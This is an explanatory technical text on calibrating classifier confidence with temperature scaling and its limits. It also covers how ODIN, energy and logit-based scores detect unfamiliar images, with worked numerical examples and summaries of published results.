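Of the requirements for a calibration set, size is usually the easiest to meet. A thousand examples were enough in the previous section's worked example, and adding more soon stops helping because the remaining error has other causes. In *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the calibration set for an ImageNet classifier and found that the ECE of plain temperature scaling levelled off at a moderate size.

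### What no correction of the outputs can fix

The two parts of cross-entropy, calibration error and refinement error, have exact definitions. Let f be the probabilities the network outputs for an input, and let C be the true class frequencies among all inputs with that same output. Berta and colleagues write the expected loss as:

Expected cross-entropy = E[Σ_k C_k ln(C_k / f_k)] + E[−Σ_k C_k ln C_k]

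The first term, calibration error, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true frequencies and the outputs, and it is zero when they match. The second term, refinement error, is the entropy of the true frequencies. It is high when inputs with the same output have many different labels.

At best, a post-hoc correction moves every output to C, which removes the first term, calibration error, and leaves the second, refinement error, unchanged. Part of refinement error is irreducible because even the full image may not determine the label. The rest, called grouping loss, comes from information in the image that is missing from the outputs.

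The two-class classifier from the earlier example has logits that always differ by 4 and is right 80% of the time. Suppose half of its inputs are daytime photographs, on which it is right 95% of the time, and half are night photographs, on which it is right 65% of the time.

| Photographs | Confidence at T = 2.885 | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80% | 95% | 15 points too low |
| Night | 80% | 65% | 15 points too high |
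| All | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The overall ECE is zero, yet the confidence is off by 15 percentage points on every photograph. No function of the logits can do better, because the logits are identical in both groups and 80% is the single value with the lowest loss. A method that could distinguish day from night would output 95% and 65% respectively, lowering the average cross-entropy from 0.500 to 0.423, so the grouping loss is at least 0.077.

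If a person reviewed every prediction with a confidence below 75%, for example, they would see none of the night photographs, although the classifier gets 35% of them wrong. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports that temperature scaling failed on degraded images for the same reason: rescaling moves probability between answers but adds no information about which answers are wrong.

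One way around this limit is to use the network's internal features as well as its outputs. In *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) compare each new input's features with those of the calibration examples, and sort predictions into probably right and probably wrong. They calibrate the first group in the usual way and lower the confidence of the second towards its minimum. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this produced fewer confident errors than standard calibration, with a competitive ECE. The lowered confidences are best read as warnings, because the method is not designed to match them to accuracy.

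### When the data changes

A temperature fitted on clean data is usually too low once accuracy drops. In the two-class example, the correct temperature is the logit gap divided by ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)). Suppose fog cuts accuracy from 80% to 60%. The table shows what happens for three possible effects on the logits.

| Logit gap in fog | Confidence at T = 2.885 | Accuracy | Temperature needed |
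|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (unchanged) | 80.0% | 60% | 9.87 |
| 3 | 73.9% | 60% | 7.40 |
| 1.17 | 60.0% | 60% | 2.885 |

The old temperature remains correct only if the gap shrinks to 1.17. If it shrinks less, confidence falls more slowly than accuracy and the classifier becomes overconfident again. The clean calibration set can't be used to predict how far the gap will shrink.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues measured this on a large scale in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They fitted temperatures on clean validation images, then tested the networks on images with 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each. The corrupted images still belonged to the known classes, unlike the new kinds of input ODIN is meant to detect. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE over the corrupted datasets. The ensemble averages the predictions of ten separately trained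 networks.

| Dataset and statistic | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8% | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4% | 12.9% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling helped much less on corrupted images than on clean ones, and the ECE of the scaled networks rose steeply as the corruption intensified. Ensembles stayed better calibrated but required much more computation, although five networks gave most of the benefit. On corrupted data about online advertisements, temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%.

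The problem persists with newer models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to label satellite and aerial images using features from 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained networks. They fitted each temperature on 400 clean images, then added simulated cloud, motion blur or sensor noise to the test images. At the third of five levels of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. For the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, ECE at that level was 40.0% without temperature scaling and 40.3% with it. The classifiers had an ECE of only about 4% on clean images, so a temperature fitted on those images had little to correct.

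Their measurements also suggest why confidence stayed high. Under corruption, these encoders' features changed less than those of encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs, and their confidence barely fell as the features drifted. This resembles the first row of the fog table, where the gap does not shrink. The evidence is only a correlation across encoders, though, and one encoder with similarly stable features was the least overconfident of all. Confidence also became a poor guide to which predictions to reject. Under severe corruption, discarding the least confident 10% of predictions no longer improved accuracy.

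Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, a model designed to represent uncertainty, roughly halved the overconfidence on images with heavy cloud. But it tripled ECE on clean images, from about 3.6% to 10.8%.

Moving to a new site can also cause the shift. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to detect two lung conditions in chest X-rays from one hospital system and tested them on X-rays from another. They fitted a temperature for each network and condition on 202 images from the first system. All four temperatures were between 0.75 and 0.82, because the networks were underconfident on those images.

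At the second hospital system, scaling did not reliably improve calibration. ECE barely changed, and in the worst case it was 18.1% both before and after scaling. Average confidence on wrong predictions rose in all four cases, for example from 72.1% to 76.4%, as expected, because a temperature below 1 increases every confidence. Zhang and colleagues had also used the same 202 images to choose which version of each network to keep, which may have distorted the temperatures.

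### Calibrating on several domains

Adding varied data to the calibration set does not solve the problem if the method still fits only one temperature. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) fitted a single temperature on a mixture of 76 versions of ImageNet, one clean and 75 corrupted. As in the day and night example, the network looked calibrated on the mixture but was much less so on the individual versions.

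Their alternative treats each source of data as a separate domain:

1. Fit a temperature on each domain separately.
2. Label every calibration image with the temperature of its domain.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts this temperature from the network's internal features.
4. For each new image, use the regression to choose the temperature.

The table gives the average ECE on domains that Yu and colleagues left out of the calibration set. The second dataset contains microscope images of cells from different experiments, and the third contains photographs of landmarks from different users.

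| Dataset and network | Uncalibrated | One temperature | Multi-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 6.9% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| Cell images, ResNeXt-50 | 20.7% | 11.8% | 5.1% |
| Landmarks, ResNet-50 | 11.4% | 10.8% | 9.8% |

The gain was large on the cell images and modest elsewhere. With a Vision Transformer on corrupted ImageNet, it was only 0.15 points. More flexible regressions did not do significantly better than the linear one. The method needs labelled examples from several domains, a record of each example's domain, and access to the network's features. A hospital group with labelled scans from many sites could use it, unlike a developer with data from only one site. The method should work best when a new domain resembles those in the calibration set.

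### A temperature for each class or input

Other methods vary the temperature without using domain information. Class-based temperature scaling, from 2021, fits one temperature per class. On ImageNet that means 1,000 parameters, and a calibration set of 5,000 images would have only about five images for each. SMART, which Guo, Tao and colleagues introduced in 2026, sets each input's temperature from its logit margin, the gap between its two largest logits. It converts the margin to a temperature with a small neural network that has 49 parameters regardless of the number of classes.

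The margin, unlike the largest logit alone, limits which temperatures could be right. Suppose a ten-class network should have 80% confidence on an image with a margin of 4. If only one rival class matters, the required temperature is 4 / ln 4, or 2.885, as in the two-class example. If all nine rivals tie, it is 4 / ln 36, or 1.12. All other cases fall between these values.

These are some of the ECE results that Guo, Tao and colleagues report.

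| Dataset and network | Uncalibrated | One temperature | One per class | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.53% | 5.61% | 3.67% | 1.37% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.65% | 2.17% | 2.17% | 0.52% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 5.62% | 3.60% | 4.65% | 0.48% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/32 | 6.39% | 3.93% | 2.12% | 0.71% |

Class-based temperatures helped in two of these four cases, made no difference in one and did worse than a single temperature in the other. SMART was best in all four, but its training also gives it an advantage, because it minimises a smoothed version of ECE, while plain temperature scaling minimises cross-entropy.

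In a separate comparison, SMART trained on cross-entropy had an ECE of 3.62% for ViT-B/16, a Vision Transformer, barely better than the 3.73% of plain temperature scaling. Fitting the single temperature to smoothed ECE lowered ECE only to 3.08%, so the large gain required both the margin and the smoothed-ECE objective. For ResNet-50, the margin helped even with cross-entropy, cutting ECE from 2.04% to 0.93%.

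Lowering cross-entropy can raise ECE. As training on cross-entropy continued for another Vision Transformer, the loss fell by 15% while ECE rose by 8%. A method trained on ECE will naturally score well on ECE, and Guo, Tao and colleagues do not claim that SMART gives the best probabilities by every measure.

Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, use only two parameters, a and b:

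T = a(1 − q) + b

Here q is the input's confidence quantile, the share of calibration examples whose confidence is no higher than the input's. If a and b are both 1, a prediction at the 90th percentile gets a temperature of 1.1 and one at the 10th percentile gets 1.9, so less confident predictions get a stronger correction. The method, called QaTS, fits a and b by minimising cross-entropy. The table gives its ECE for Vision Transformers on versions of CIFAR-100, including an imbalanced one in which some classes have far fewer examples than others.

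| Test condition | Uncalibrated | One temperature | QaTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10.79% | 9.43% | 2.26% |
| Mildest corruption | 15.66% | 13.85% | 3.35% |
| Strongest corruption | 32.96% | 29.27% | 9.89% |
| Extreme class imbalance | 52.51% | 49.15% | 8.37% |

Chakraborty and colleagues fitted both methods on clean data before testing them on corrupted images, so the results measure performance under distribution shift. However, plain temperature scaling did surprisingly badly even on clean images, where it removed only about an eighth of the ECE. In the 2017 comparison, it removed more than 90% for a ResNet on CIFAR-100. The difference in networks might explain this gap, but an optimiser that failed to converge could also produce it. Other groups therefore need to confirm the size of the advantage over plain temperature scaling.

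They also tried replacing the straight line in the formula with a line that bends at several points. With ten segments, ECE on clean images was almost unchanged at 2.25%, but under the strongest corruption it rose from 9.89% to 10.64%. The extra parameters fitted details of the calibration set that did not carry over to new conditions.

QaTS and SMART both calculate the temperature from the logits, so neither could separate the day and night photographs. QaTS has the same limit under distribution shift. It helps when corruption lowers an image's confidence, because the image's quantile falls and QaTS raises the temperature, but the temperature stays low if the network remains highly confident on a corrupted image.

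### When annotators disagree

The calibration set also needs correct labels, because random labelling errors make the fitted temperature too high. If a two-class network is right 95% of the time and 5% of the labels are flipped at random, it will appear to be right only 90.5% of the time, and fitting will lower its confidence to match.

Majority voting causes the opposite error. Suppose 70% of annotators call a blurry image a dog and 30% call it a cat. Majority voting labels the image "dog". If the network also predicts "dog" on all such images, the loss on them falls as T approaches 0. If the logit gap is 2, the network's confidence at T = 1 is 88%, and matching the annotators would require raising T to 2 / ln(0.7/0.3), or 2.36. Clear images that the network gets wrong raise the fitted temperature, but it still ends up too low for the ambiguous ones.

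Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* with an artificial dataset in which the labels for one of three clusters were split 70/30. Temperature scaling on majority labels chose T = 0.62, which improved ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% against the majority labels but worsened it from 6.26% to 9.64% against labels drawn from the real split. On CIFAR-10H, a set of CIFAR-10 images with about 51 human labels each, a ResNet-50 needed a temperature of 3.18 to match the annotators, but fitting to majority labels gave 2.03.

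The problem seems to be greater in language than in simple image recognition. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared the two kinds of label on CIFAR-10H and on ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. The temperature that best matched the annotators was higher than the one from majority labels in all nine combinations of model and dataset. It was about 1.3 times as high for images and 2.2 to 3.5 times as high for sentences.

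Dogah measured the increase in error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted and target probabilities, summed over classes and averaged over examples. Using majority labels raised the score by an average of 0.003 for images and 0.079 for sentences. However, Dogah fitted the two temperatures on different examples, and ChaosNLI contains sentences chosen for their ambiguity, so part of the increase for sentences may come from a shift in the data.

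More flexible calibration does not help if the labels leave out disagreement among annotators. Tao and colleagues found that Dirichlet calibration, a form of matrix scaling, matched the annotators less well than temperature scaling when both were fitted on majority labels. Fitting the temperature on the full distribution of annotators' answers corrects this problem. Using one randomly chosen answer per example works about as well, because the random choices reproduce the disagreement across the set. This method needs only one label per example, whereas a majority vote needs several and then discards the disagreement.

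When only majority labels exist, Tao and colleagues soften them using the model's own confidence, which cut ECE by 9% to 77% compared with temperature scaling. The wide range makes this a weaker substitute for real annotations. Majority labels are appropriate if the system has to predict a panel's decision, but not if it has to predict one doctor's conclusion.

### Small differences in ECE

Many of the gains claimed for newer methods are fractions of a percentage point, close to the limit of what ECE can measure. Berta and colleagues note that binned estimates may not approach the true value even as the test set grows. Noise in small bins raises ECE because every gap counts as positive, so random errors add up instead of cancelling.

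Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 1,000 predictions with confidences near 80%, spread evenly over ten narrow bins. With 100 predictions per bin, a bin's accuracy will typically differ from its confidence by about 3 points through chance alone. The measured ECE will therefore be about 3%, although the true value is zero. With 10,000 predictions in total, it would be about 1%. This error is smaller when most confidences are close to 100%, as on CIFAR-10, but so are the differences between good methods. For one network on CIFAR-10, QaTS had an ECE of 0.49% and its closest competitor 0.54%, a difference equivalent to about five predictions in a test set of 10,000 images.

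Cross-entropy and the Brier score can be computed without bins. Berta and colleagues estimate calibration error without bins too, by fitting a correction and measuring how much it reduces the loss on held-out data. If the correction is a single temperature, any miscalibration it cannot remove is counted as refinement error.

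## Why ODIN uses a very high temperature

ODIN scores an image by its maximum softmax probability, usually after dividing the logits by a temperature of T = 1,000. It also alters the image slightly, a separate step that works at any temperature. At T = 1,000, a ten-class classifier gives every image a confidence close to 10%. The confidence is 10.09% if the top logit is 10 higher than each of the other nine, and 10.05% if the top logit is only 5 higher.

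These scores don't work as probabilities. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) tested one network that classified about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so confidences near 10% would be about 85 percentage points too low. But detection depends only on the order of the scores, so a threshold of 10.07% separates the two images above just as well as a threshold of 50% would separate scores of 90% and 10%.

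The temperature used for detection therefore has a different purpose from the one fitted for calibration, and developers choose it differently.

| | Calibration | Detection with ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Confidence matches accuracy | Familiar images score higher than unfamiliar ones |
| Images used to choose T | Familiar, with labels | Familiar and unfamiliar |
| Quantity minimised | Usually cross-entropy | FPR95 |
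| Typical T for CIFAR networks | About 1.4 to 2.1 | 1,000 |
| Effect of doubling T | Confidence becomes too low | Order barely changes |

Liang, Li and Srikant tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and kept the one with the lowest FPR95 on 1,000 held-out images from each unfamiliar dataset. The usual choice, 1,000, was the highest value they tried. A system that needs both a calibrated confidence and a detection score can compute them from the same network, using a different temperature for each.

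### How temperature changes the order

Suppose a classifier outputs logits for dog, cat and truck, in that order. It outputs 8, 6 and 0 for a familiar photograph of a dog, and 5, 2 and 2 for an unfamiliar image. The table shows the confidence for each image at several temperatures.

| T | Dog photograph | Unfamiliar image | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.909 | Wrong |
| 2 | 0.721 | 0.691 | Right |
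| 10 | 0.441 | 0.403 | Right |
| 100 | 0.34443 | 0.34003 | Right |
| 1,000 | 0.33444 | 0.33400 | Right |

The order changes at a temperature of about 1.48. It depends on the gaps between the top logit and the others, which are 2 and 8 for the dog photograph and 3 and 3 for the unfamiliar image. Each gap adds exp(−gap/T) to the denominator of the softmax, and a larger denominator means lower confidence.

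At T = 1, the cat logit adds 0.135 for the dog photograph and the truck logit adds only 0.0003, so the confidence depends almost entirely on the gap between the dog and cat logits. The very low truck logit is good evidence that the image resembles something in the training data, but it has almost no effect on the score. Widening the gap between the dog and truck logits from 8 to 80 would raise the confidence by less than 0.001. At T = 1,000, the cat and truck logits add 0.998 and 0.992, and a one-unit change in either gap has almost the same effect on the score.

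With only two classes there is one gap, and the confidence is sigmoid(gap/T). A larger gap gives a higher confidence at any temperature. Gaps of 2 and 3 give confidences of 0.881 and 0.953 at T = 1, and 0.50050 and 0.50075 at T = 1,000. Apart from rounding errors, AUROC and FPR95 are the same at every temperature, so raising T cannot improve a two-class detector.

With three or more classes, a temperature fitted for calibration can also change how images rank by confidence, but the effect is usually small. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, studied a related task, in which a classifier declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. For three networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently improved ECE but left performance on this task largely unchanged. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*,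 instead chose the temperature that best ranked correct held-out predictions above incorrect ones. This is closer to what ODIN does, although ODIN aims to rank familiar images above unfamiliar ones.

### Deriving the score at high temperatures

Let Δ_k be the gap between the largest logit and the logit of class k. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the exponential of the largest scaled logit gives the confidence S in terms of the gaps alone:

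S = 1 / Σ_k exp(−Δ_k / T)

When x is small, exp(−x) is approximately 1 − x + x²/2. If T is much larger than the gaps, then:

S ≈ 1 / Σ_k [1 − Δ_k/T + Δ_k²/(2T²)]

The sum covers all K classes, but the predicted class has a gap of zero and contributes only a 1. The other K − 1 classes can be summarised by two averages, the mean logit gap (U1) and the mean squared gap (U2):

U1 = Σ_k Δ_k / (K − 1)

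U2 = Σ_k Δ_k² / (K − 1)

Substituting them into the sum gives:

S ≈ 1 / [K − ((K − 1)/T) × (U1 − U2/(2T))]

K and T are the same for every image, so only U1 − U2/(2T) varies, and confidence rises with it. At high temperatures, ranking images by confidence is therefore almost the same as ranking them by this quantity.

The dog photograph has a U1 of (2 + 8)/2 = 5 and a U2 of (4 + 64)/2 = 34. The unfamiliar image has a U1 of 3 and a U2 of 9.

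| T | U1 − U2/(2T), dog photograph | U1 − U2/(2T), unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.300 | 2.550 |
| 100 | 4.830 | 2.955 |
| 1,000 | 4.983 | 2.996 |

The formula is unreliable at low temperatures. It gives T = 6.25 as the temperature where the order changes, while the exact softmax gives T = 1.48, because a gap of 8 is not small compared with either temperature.

U1 helps detection if the top logit stands out more on familiar images. U2 works against it, because the formula subtracts U2 and familiar images tend to have larger values of it. The reason is clearer when U2 is split into two parts:

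U2 = U1² + variance of the gaps

For the dog photograph, this is 25 + 9. For the unfamiliar image, it is 9 + 0, because its two gaps are equal. So if two images have the same mean gap, the one with more uneven gaps gets the lower score. Raising T reduces this penalty. At T = 1,000, the penalty takes only 0.017 off the dog photograph's mean gap of 5.

### Why the gains level off

As T goes to infinity, the U2 term disappears and only U1 affects the order. Liang, Li and Srikant prove this by showing that T × (K − 1/S) approaches (K − 1) × U1. At T = 1,000, T × (K − 1/S) is 9.97 for the dog photograph, where the limit is 10, and 5.99 for the unfamiliar image, where the limit is 6.

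FPR95 therefore approaches a fixed value, the share of unfamiliar images whose U1 is above the threshold that 95% of familiar images pass. Once the temperature is high enough that U1 almost entirely determines the ranking, raising the temperature further has little effect. In the example, the U2 term for the dog photograph is only about 3% of U1 by T = 100.

This matches what Liang, Li and Srikant observed when they varied the temperature without altering the images. On networks trained on CIFAR-10, detection improved as T rose, but the gains levelled off above about T = 100. Developers can therefore use T = 1,000 without tuning the value precisely, whereas a calibration temperature of 4 would be far too high for a network that needs 2.

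### Logit patterns in real images

The derivation shows how a high temperature reorders the scores, but whether the new order is better depends on the logits that real images produce. Liang, Li and Srikant measured these logits in a DenseNet, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. U1 tended to be larger for CIFAR-10 images than for images from other datasets. Among images with a similar U1, the CIFAR-10 images had a higher average U2.

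One of their examples, a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog, follows the same pattern as the dog photograph above. The second-largest logit was for "cat" and was close to the largest, while the logits for vehicles were much lower. For an image from Tiny ImageNet, a dataset the network had not seen, one logit was large and the rest were close together. They suggest that the gaps between logits are uneven for familiar images because some of the training classes share features and others do not. A dog looks somewhat like a cat and nothing like a truck, but an image from outside the training classes may not resemble some classes much more than others.

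Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a similar difference in U1 with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The average logit was often similar for familiar and unfamiliar images, but familiar images had a higher top logit and lower logits for the other classes.

This pattern isn't guaranteed. If the logits 8, 6 and 0 had come from the unfamiliar image and 5, 2 and 2 from the familiar one, the familiar image would have had the higher maximum softmax probability at T = 1 but the lower one at T = 1,000. This could happen if an unfamiliar object resembled some of the training classes and not others. In another of Liang, Li and Srikant's examples, a network was trained on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, including apples but not red peppers. Its logits for a photograph of a red pepper were very similar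 to those for an apple.

A high temperature is not always best. They tuned ODIN for 66 combinations of network, training classes and unfamiliar dataset drawn from CIFAR. The best temperature was 1,000 for 55 of them and 1 for the other 11:

| Training classes | Unfamiliar images | Networks for which T = 1 was best |
|---|---|---|
| 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 3 of 3 |
| 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | Two kinds of random noise | 3 of 3 for each kind |
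| All of CIFAR-100 | Two kinds of random noise | 1 of 3 for each kind |

These choices don't isolate the effect of temperature, because Liang, Li and Srikant tuned it together with the size of the change to the image. At T = 1, all of ODIN's improvement over plain confidence must come from changing the image. Still, the best result in these cases did not require a high temperature.

Other work on unfamiliar classes also found a low temperature best. *Solution for OOD-CV Workshop SSB Challenge 2024 (Open-Set Recognition Track)*, a competition entry on recognising images from classes missing from the training set, used maximum softmax probability and chose T = 1.1 after extensive experiments.

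A very high temperature may also do worse when there are many classes, because U1 gives every class equal weight. Liang, Hou and colleagues found that the lowest logits of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap heavily, so including them mostly adds noise. Their method, LogitGap, starts from U1 but averages the gaps over only the N largest logits. With CLIP and 100 ImageNet classes, it worked well when N was 20% to 50% of the number of classes, and FPR95 rose when N was much smaller or larger.

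Changing N has a similar effect to changing the temperature. If N is 2, LogitGap is the gap between the top two logits, which also determines how confidence ranks images as T approaches 0. If N covers all the classes, LogitGap equals U1, the limit at high temperatures. The best ranking may lie between these limits. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) points out that no logit scale between them is the natural one. Rescaling the logits can therefore make a softmax-based score look better or worse in a comparison.

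### Maximum-logit and energy scores

If a high temperature works by undoing the softmax, a detector could use the logits directly. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that follow-up studies reached this conclusion about ODIN, which led to scores based on the largest logit. The maximum-logit score is the value of the largest logit, so dividing every logit by the same temperature does not change how it ranks images.

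The maximum-logit score is closely related to U1, which is the largest logit minus the average of the others. If the average logit were the same for every image, the two scores would rank images identically. However, raising or lowering all of an image's logits by the same amount changes the maximum-logit score but not U1. For example, adding 4 to each logit of the unfamiliar image gives 9, 6 and 6. Its confidence and U1 stay the same, but its largest logit now exceeds the dog photograph's 8. ODIN's high temperature therefore recovers information about the differences between logits, but not about their absolute level.

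Both scores avoid a problem that confidence has when many classes look alike. For example, a network with 1,000 classes might give a familiar photograph a logit of 10 for each of five similar dog breeds and 0 for every other class, but give an unfamiliar image 9 for one class and 0 for the rest.

| Score | Familiar photograph | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence at T = 1 | 19.8% | 89.0% |
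| Mean logit gap (U1) | 9.96 | 9.00 |
| Maximum logit | 10 | 9 |

At T = 1, the softmax splits the probability among the five breeds, so the familiar photograph gets a much lower score. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) identified this problem in networks trained on ImageNet and on Places365, a dataset of 365 scene categories. In both cases, the maximum logit detected unfamiliar images better than confidence did, by more than 10 percentage points on some test datasets.

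Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that combines all the logits:

F = T × ln Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

F is the negative of what physicists call the free energy, so it should be higher for familiar images. At T = 1, F is 8.13 for the dog photograph and 5.09 for the unfamiliar image in the three-class example, which is the expected order.

Liu and colleagues also show how the energy score relates to confidence. At T = 1:

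ln(confidence) = largest logit − F

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for familiar images, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference that a detector needs. In one of their examples, a familiar image and an unfamiliar one had confidences of 1.00 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

Raising the temperature helps confidence but not the energy score. When Liu and colleagues raised T from 1 to 1,000, energy separated familiar and unfamiliar images less well, so they recommend T = 1. An expansion like the one above suggests why. At high temperatures, F is approximately T × ln K plus the average logit. The first term is the same for every image, and Liang, Hou and colleagues found that the average logit often differs little between familiar and unfamiliar images.

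The next table shows what each score uses to rank images at very low and very high temperatures.

| Score | As T approaches 0 | As T becomes very large |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Largest logit minus the second largest | Largest logit minus the average of the others (U1) |
| Energy | Largest logit | Average of all the logits |

No single score consistently performs best in experiments. The figures below are FPR95 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over six unfamiliar datasets. The second row is from *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024). The ODIN figures are for the whole method, so they do not isolate the effect of temperature.

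| Source and network | Confidence, T = 1 | Energy, T = 1 | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Wide ResNet | 51.04% | 33.01% | 35.71% |
| Djurisic and colleagues, DenseNet | 48.73% | 26.55% | 24.57% |
| Liang, Hou and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 37.17% | 48.25% | 63.81% |

In the first two rows, energy and ODIN perform similarly, and both do far better than plain confidence. In the third, plain confidence does best. Liang, Hou and colleagues used some different unfamiliar images, but that does not explain the reversal, because ODIN also did much worse than confidence on datasets that all three groups used, such as photographs of house numbers.

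LogitGap had an FPR95 of 34.91% on the same ResNet-50, slightly better than confidence. A score based on logit gaps can therefore work on this network, and ODIN's change to the image may have caused some of its errors, but this comparison does not separate the effect of that change from the effect of the high temperature. Energy had an AUROC of 90.0%, almost the same as confidence at 89.8%, so its higher FPR95 probably reflects a small group of familiar images with unusually low scores.

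All of these scores treat every image's logits in the same way. Djurisic and colleagues instead multiply each image's logits by its own factor before computing the energy score. The factor compares the total activity in the layer before the logits with the activity of that layer's most active units, and it tends to be larger for familiar images. On the DenseNet in the table, this reduced FPR95 to 12.13%, about half of ODIN's figure. The improvement depends on information from that layer that no single temperature can recover from the logits.

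## ODIN's input perturbation and the complete detector

Besides raising the temperature, ODIN applies an input perturbation before scoring an image: it moves every pixel slightly in whichever direction makes the network more confident. Confidence rises for almost every image, but it tends to rise more for images that resemble the training data.

### The perturbation formula

ODIN computes the altered image, x̃, from the original image, x:

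x̃ = x + ε × sign(∇ log S(x))

- x is the list of the image's pixel values, each between 0 and 1. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue.
- S(x) is the network's confidence at temperature T.
- ∇ log S(x) is the gradient of the logarithm of that confidence. It has one entry for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which log confidence changes as that value increases.
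- The sign function replaces each positive entry with +1 and each negative entry with −1.
- ε is the perturbation size, the distance each value moves.

Suppose an image had only three pixel values, with gradient entries of 50, −20 and 10. With ε = 0.0014, ODIN would add 0.0014 to the first and third values and subtract 0.0014 from the second. All three would change by the same amount, even though confidence is five times as sensitive to the first as to the third.

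Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, called a grey level. A step of 0.0014 is 0.357 grey levels, which is too small to see. Rounding the altered values to whole grey levels would restore the original image, so the program has to keep them as decimals.

The formula reverses Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method, a well-known attack on neural networks. The attack moves each pixel in the direction that lowers the probability of the true class, so that the network makes a mistake. ODIN instead moves each pixel to raise the probability of the class the network already predicts. Because it does not need the true label, it also works on images that belong to none of the classes.

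### How much the confidence rises

For a small change to the image, a first-order Taylor expansion estimates the new log confidence:

log S(x + δ) ≈ log S(x) + Σ_i g_i δ_i

Here g_i is the gradient entry for pixel value i, and δ_i is the change in that value. ODIN sets δ_i to ε × sign(g_i). Multiplying a number by its own sign gives its absolute value, so:

log S(x̃) ≈ log S(x) + ε × Σ_i |g_i|

The sum of absolute values is the 1-norm of the gradient, written ‖∇ log S(x)‖₁. In the three-value example it is 50 + 20 + 10 = 80. Log confidence therefore rises by about 0.0014 × 80 = 0.112, which multiplies the confidence by about 1.12. By this estimate, no other change that moves each value by at most ε would raise the confidence more.

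At high temperatures, confidence depends almost entirely on the mean logit gap (U1), as the previous section showed. For K classes:

log S ≈ −ln K + ((K − 1) / (K × T)) × U1

The factor in front of U1 is positive and the same for every image, so the pixel changes that raise log S are also the ones that raise U1. The step therefore has this effect:

U1(x̃) ≈ U1(x) + ε × ‖∇U1(x)‖₁

Raising T from 100 to 1,000 makes the gradient of log S about ten times smaller. The pixels still change by the same amount, because ODIN uses only the gradient's signs.

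The table applies the formula to four images with invented numbers, using ε = 0.0014.

| Image | U1 before | 1-norm of the gradient of U1 | U1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 3,000 | 14.2 |
| Unfamiliar A | 10 | 1,000 | 11.4 |
| Unfamiliar B | 12 | 1,000 | 13.4 |
| Unfamiliar C | 10 | 3,500 | 14.9 |

Before the step, no threshold on U1 can separate the familiar image from A, and B has a higher score than either. After the step, a threshold of 14 accepts the familiar image and rejects both A and B. But the step makes C harder to detect, because C's score starts equal to the familiar image's and ends higher. The perturbation helps only if familiar images usually have the larger gradients.

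The scores remain very close together. If there are ten classes and each image's gaps are all equal, the familiar image and A both start at 10.09% confidence at T = 1,000. After the step, their confidences are 10.13% and 10.10%, respectively.

### Evidence that familiar images have larger gradients

The first version of the ODIN paper, *Principled Detection of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), compared gradient norms in a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. The norms tended to be smaller for unfamiliar images than for CIFAR-10 images, except when the unfamiliar images were patches cropped from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs.

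The published version compares images with the same confidence. This is a better test because the perturbation is most useful when confidence alone cannot separate two images. Familiar images again tended to have larger gradients.

They also proved that, at a high enough temperature, some values of ε strictly reduce the detection error, the smallest share of images that any threshold puts in the wrong group. These values lie between e₂/d² and e₁/d, where d is the number of pixel values and e₁ and e₂ are constants that depend on the network and the data. The upper limit falls as d grows because the step moves every pixel value, so the same ε has a larger total effect on a larger image. However, the proof assumes, without explaining why, that familiar images have larger gradients on average.

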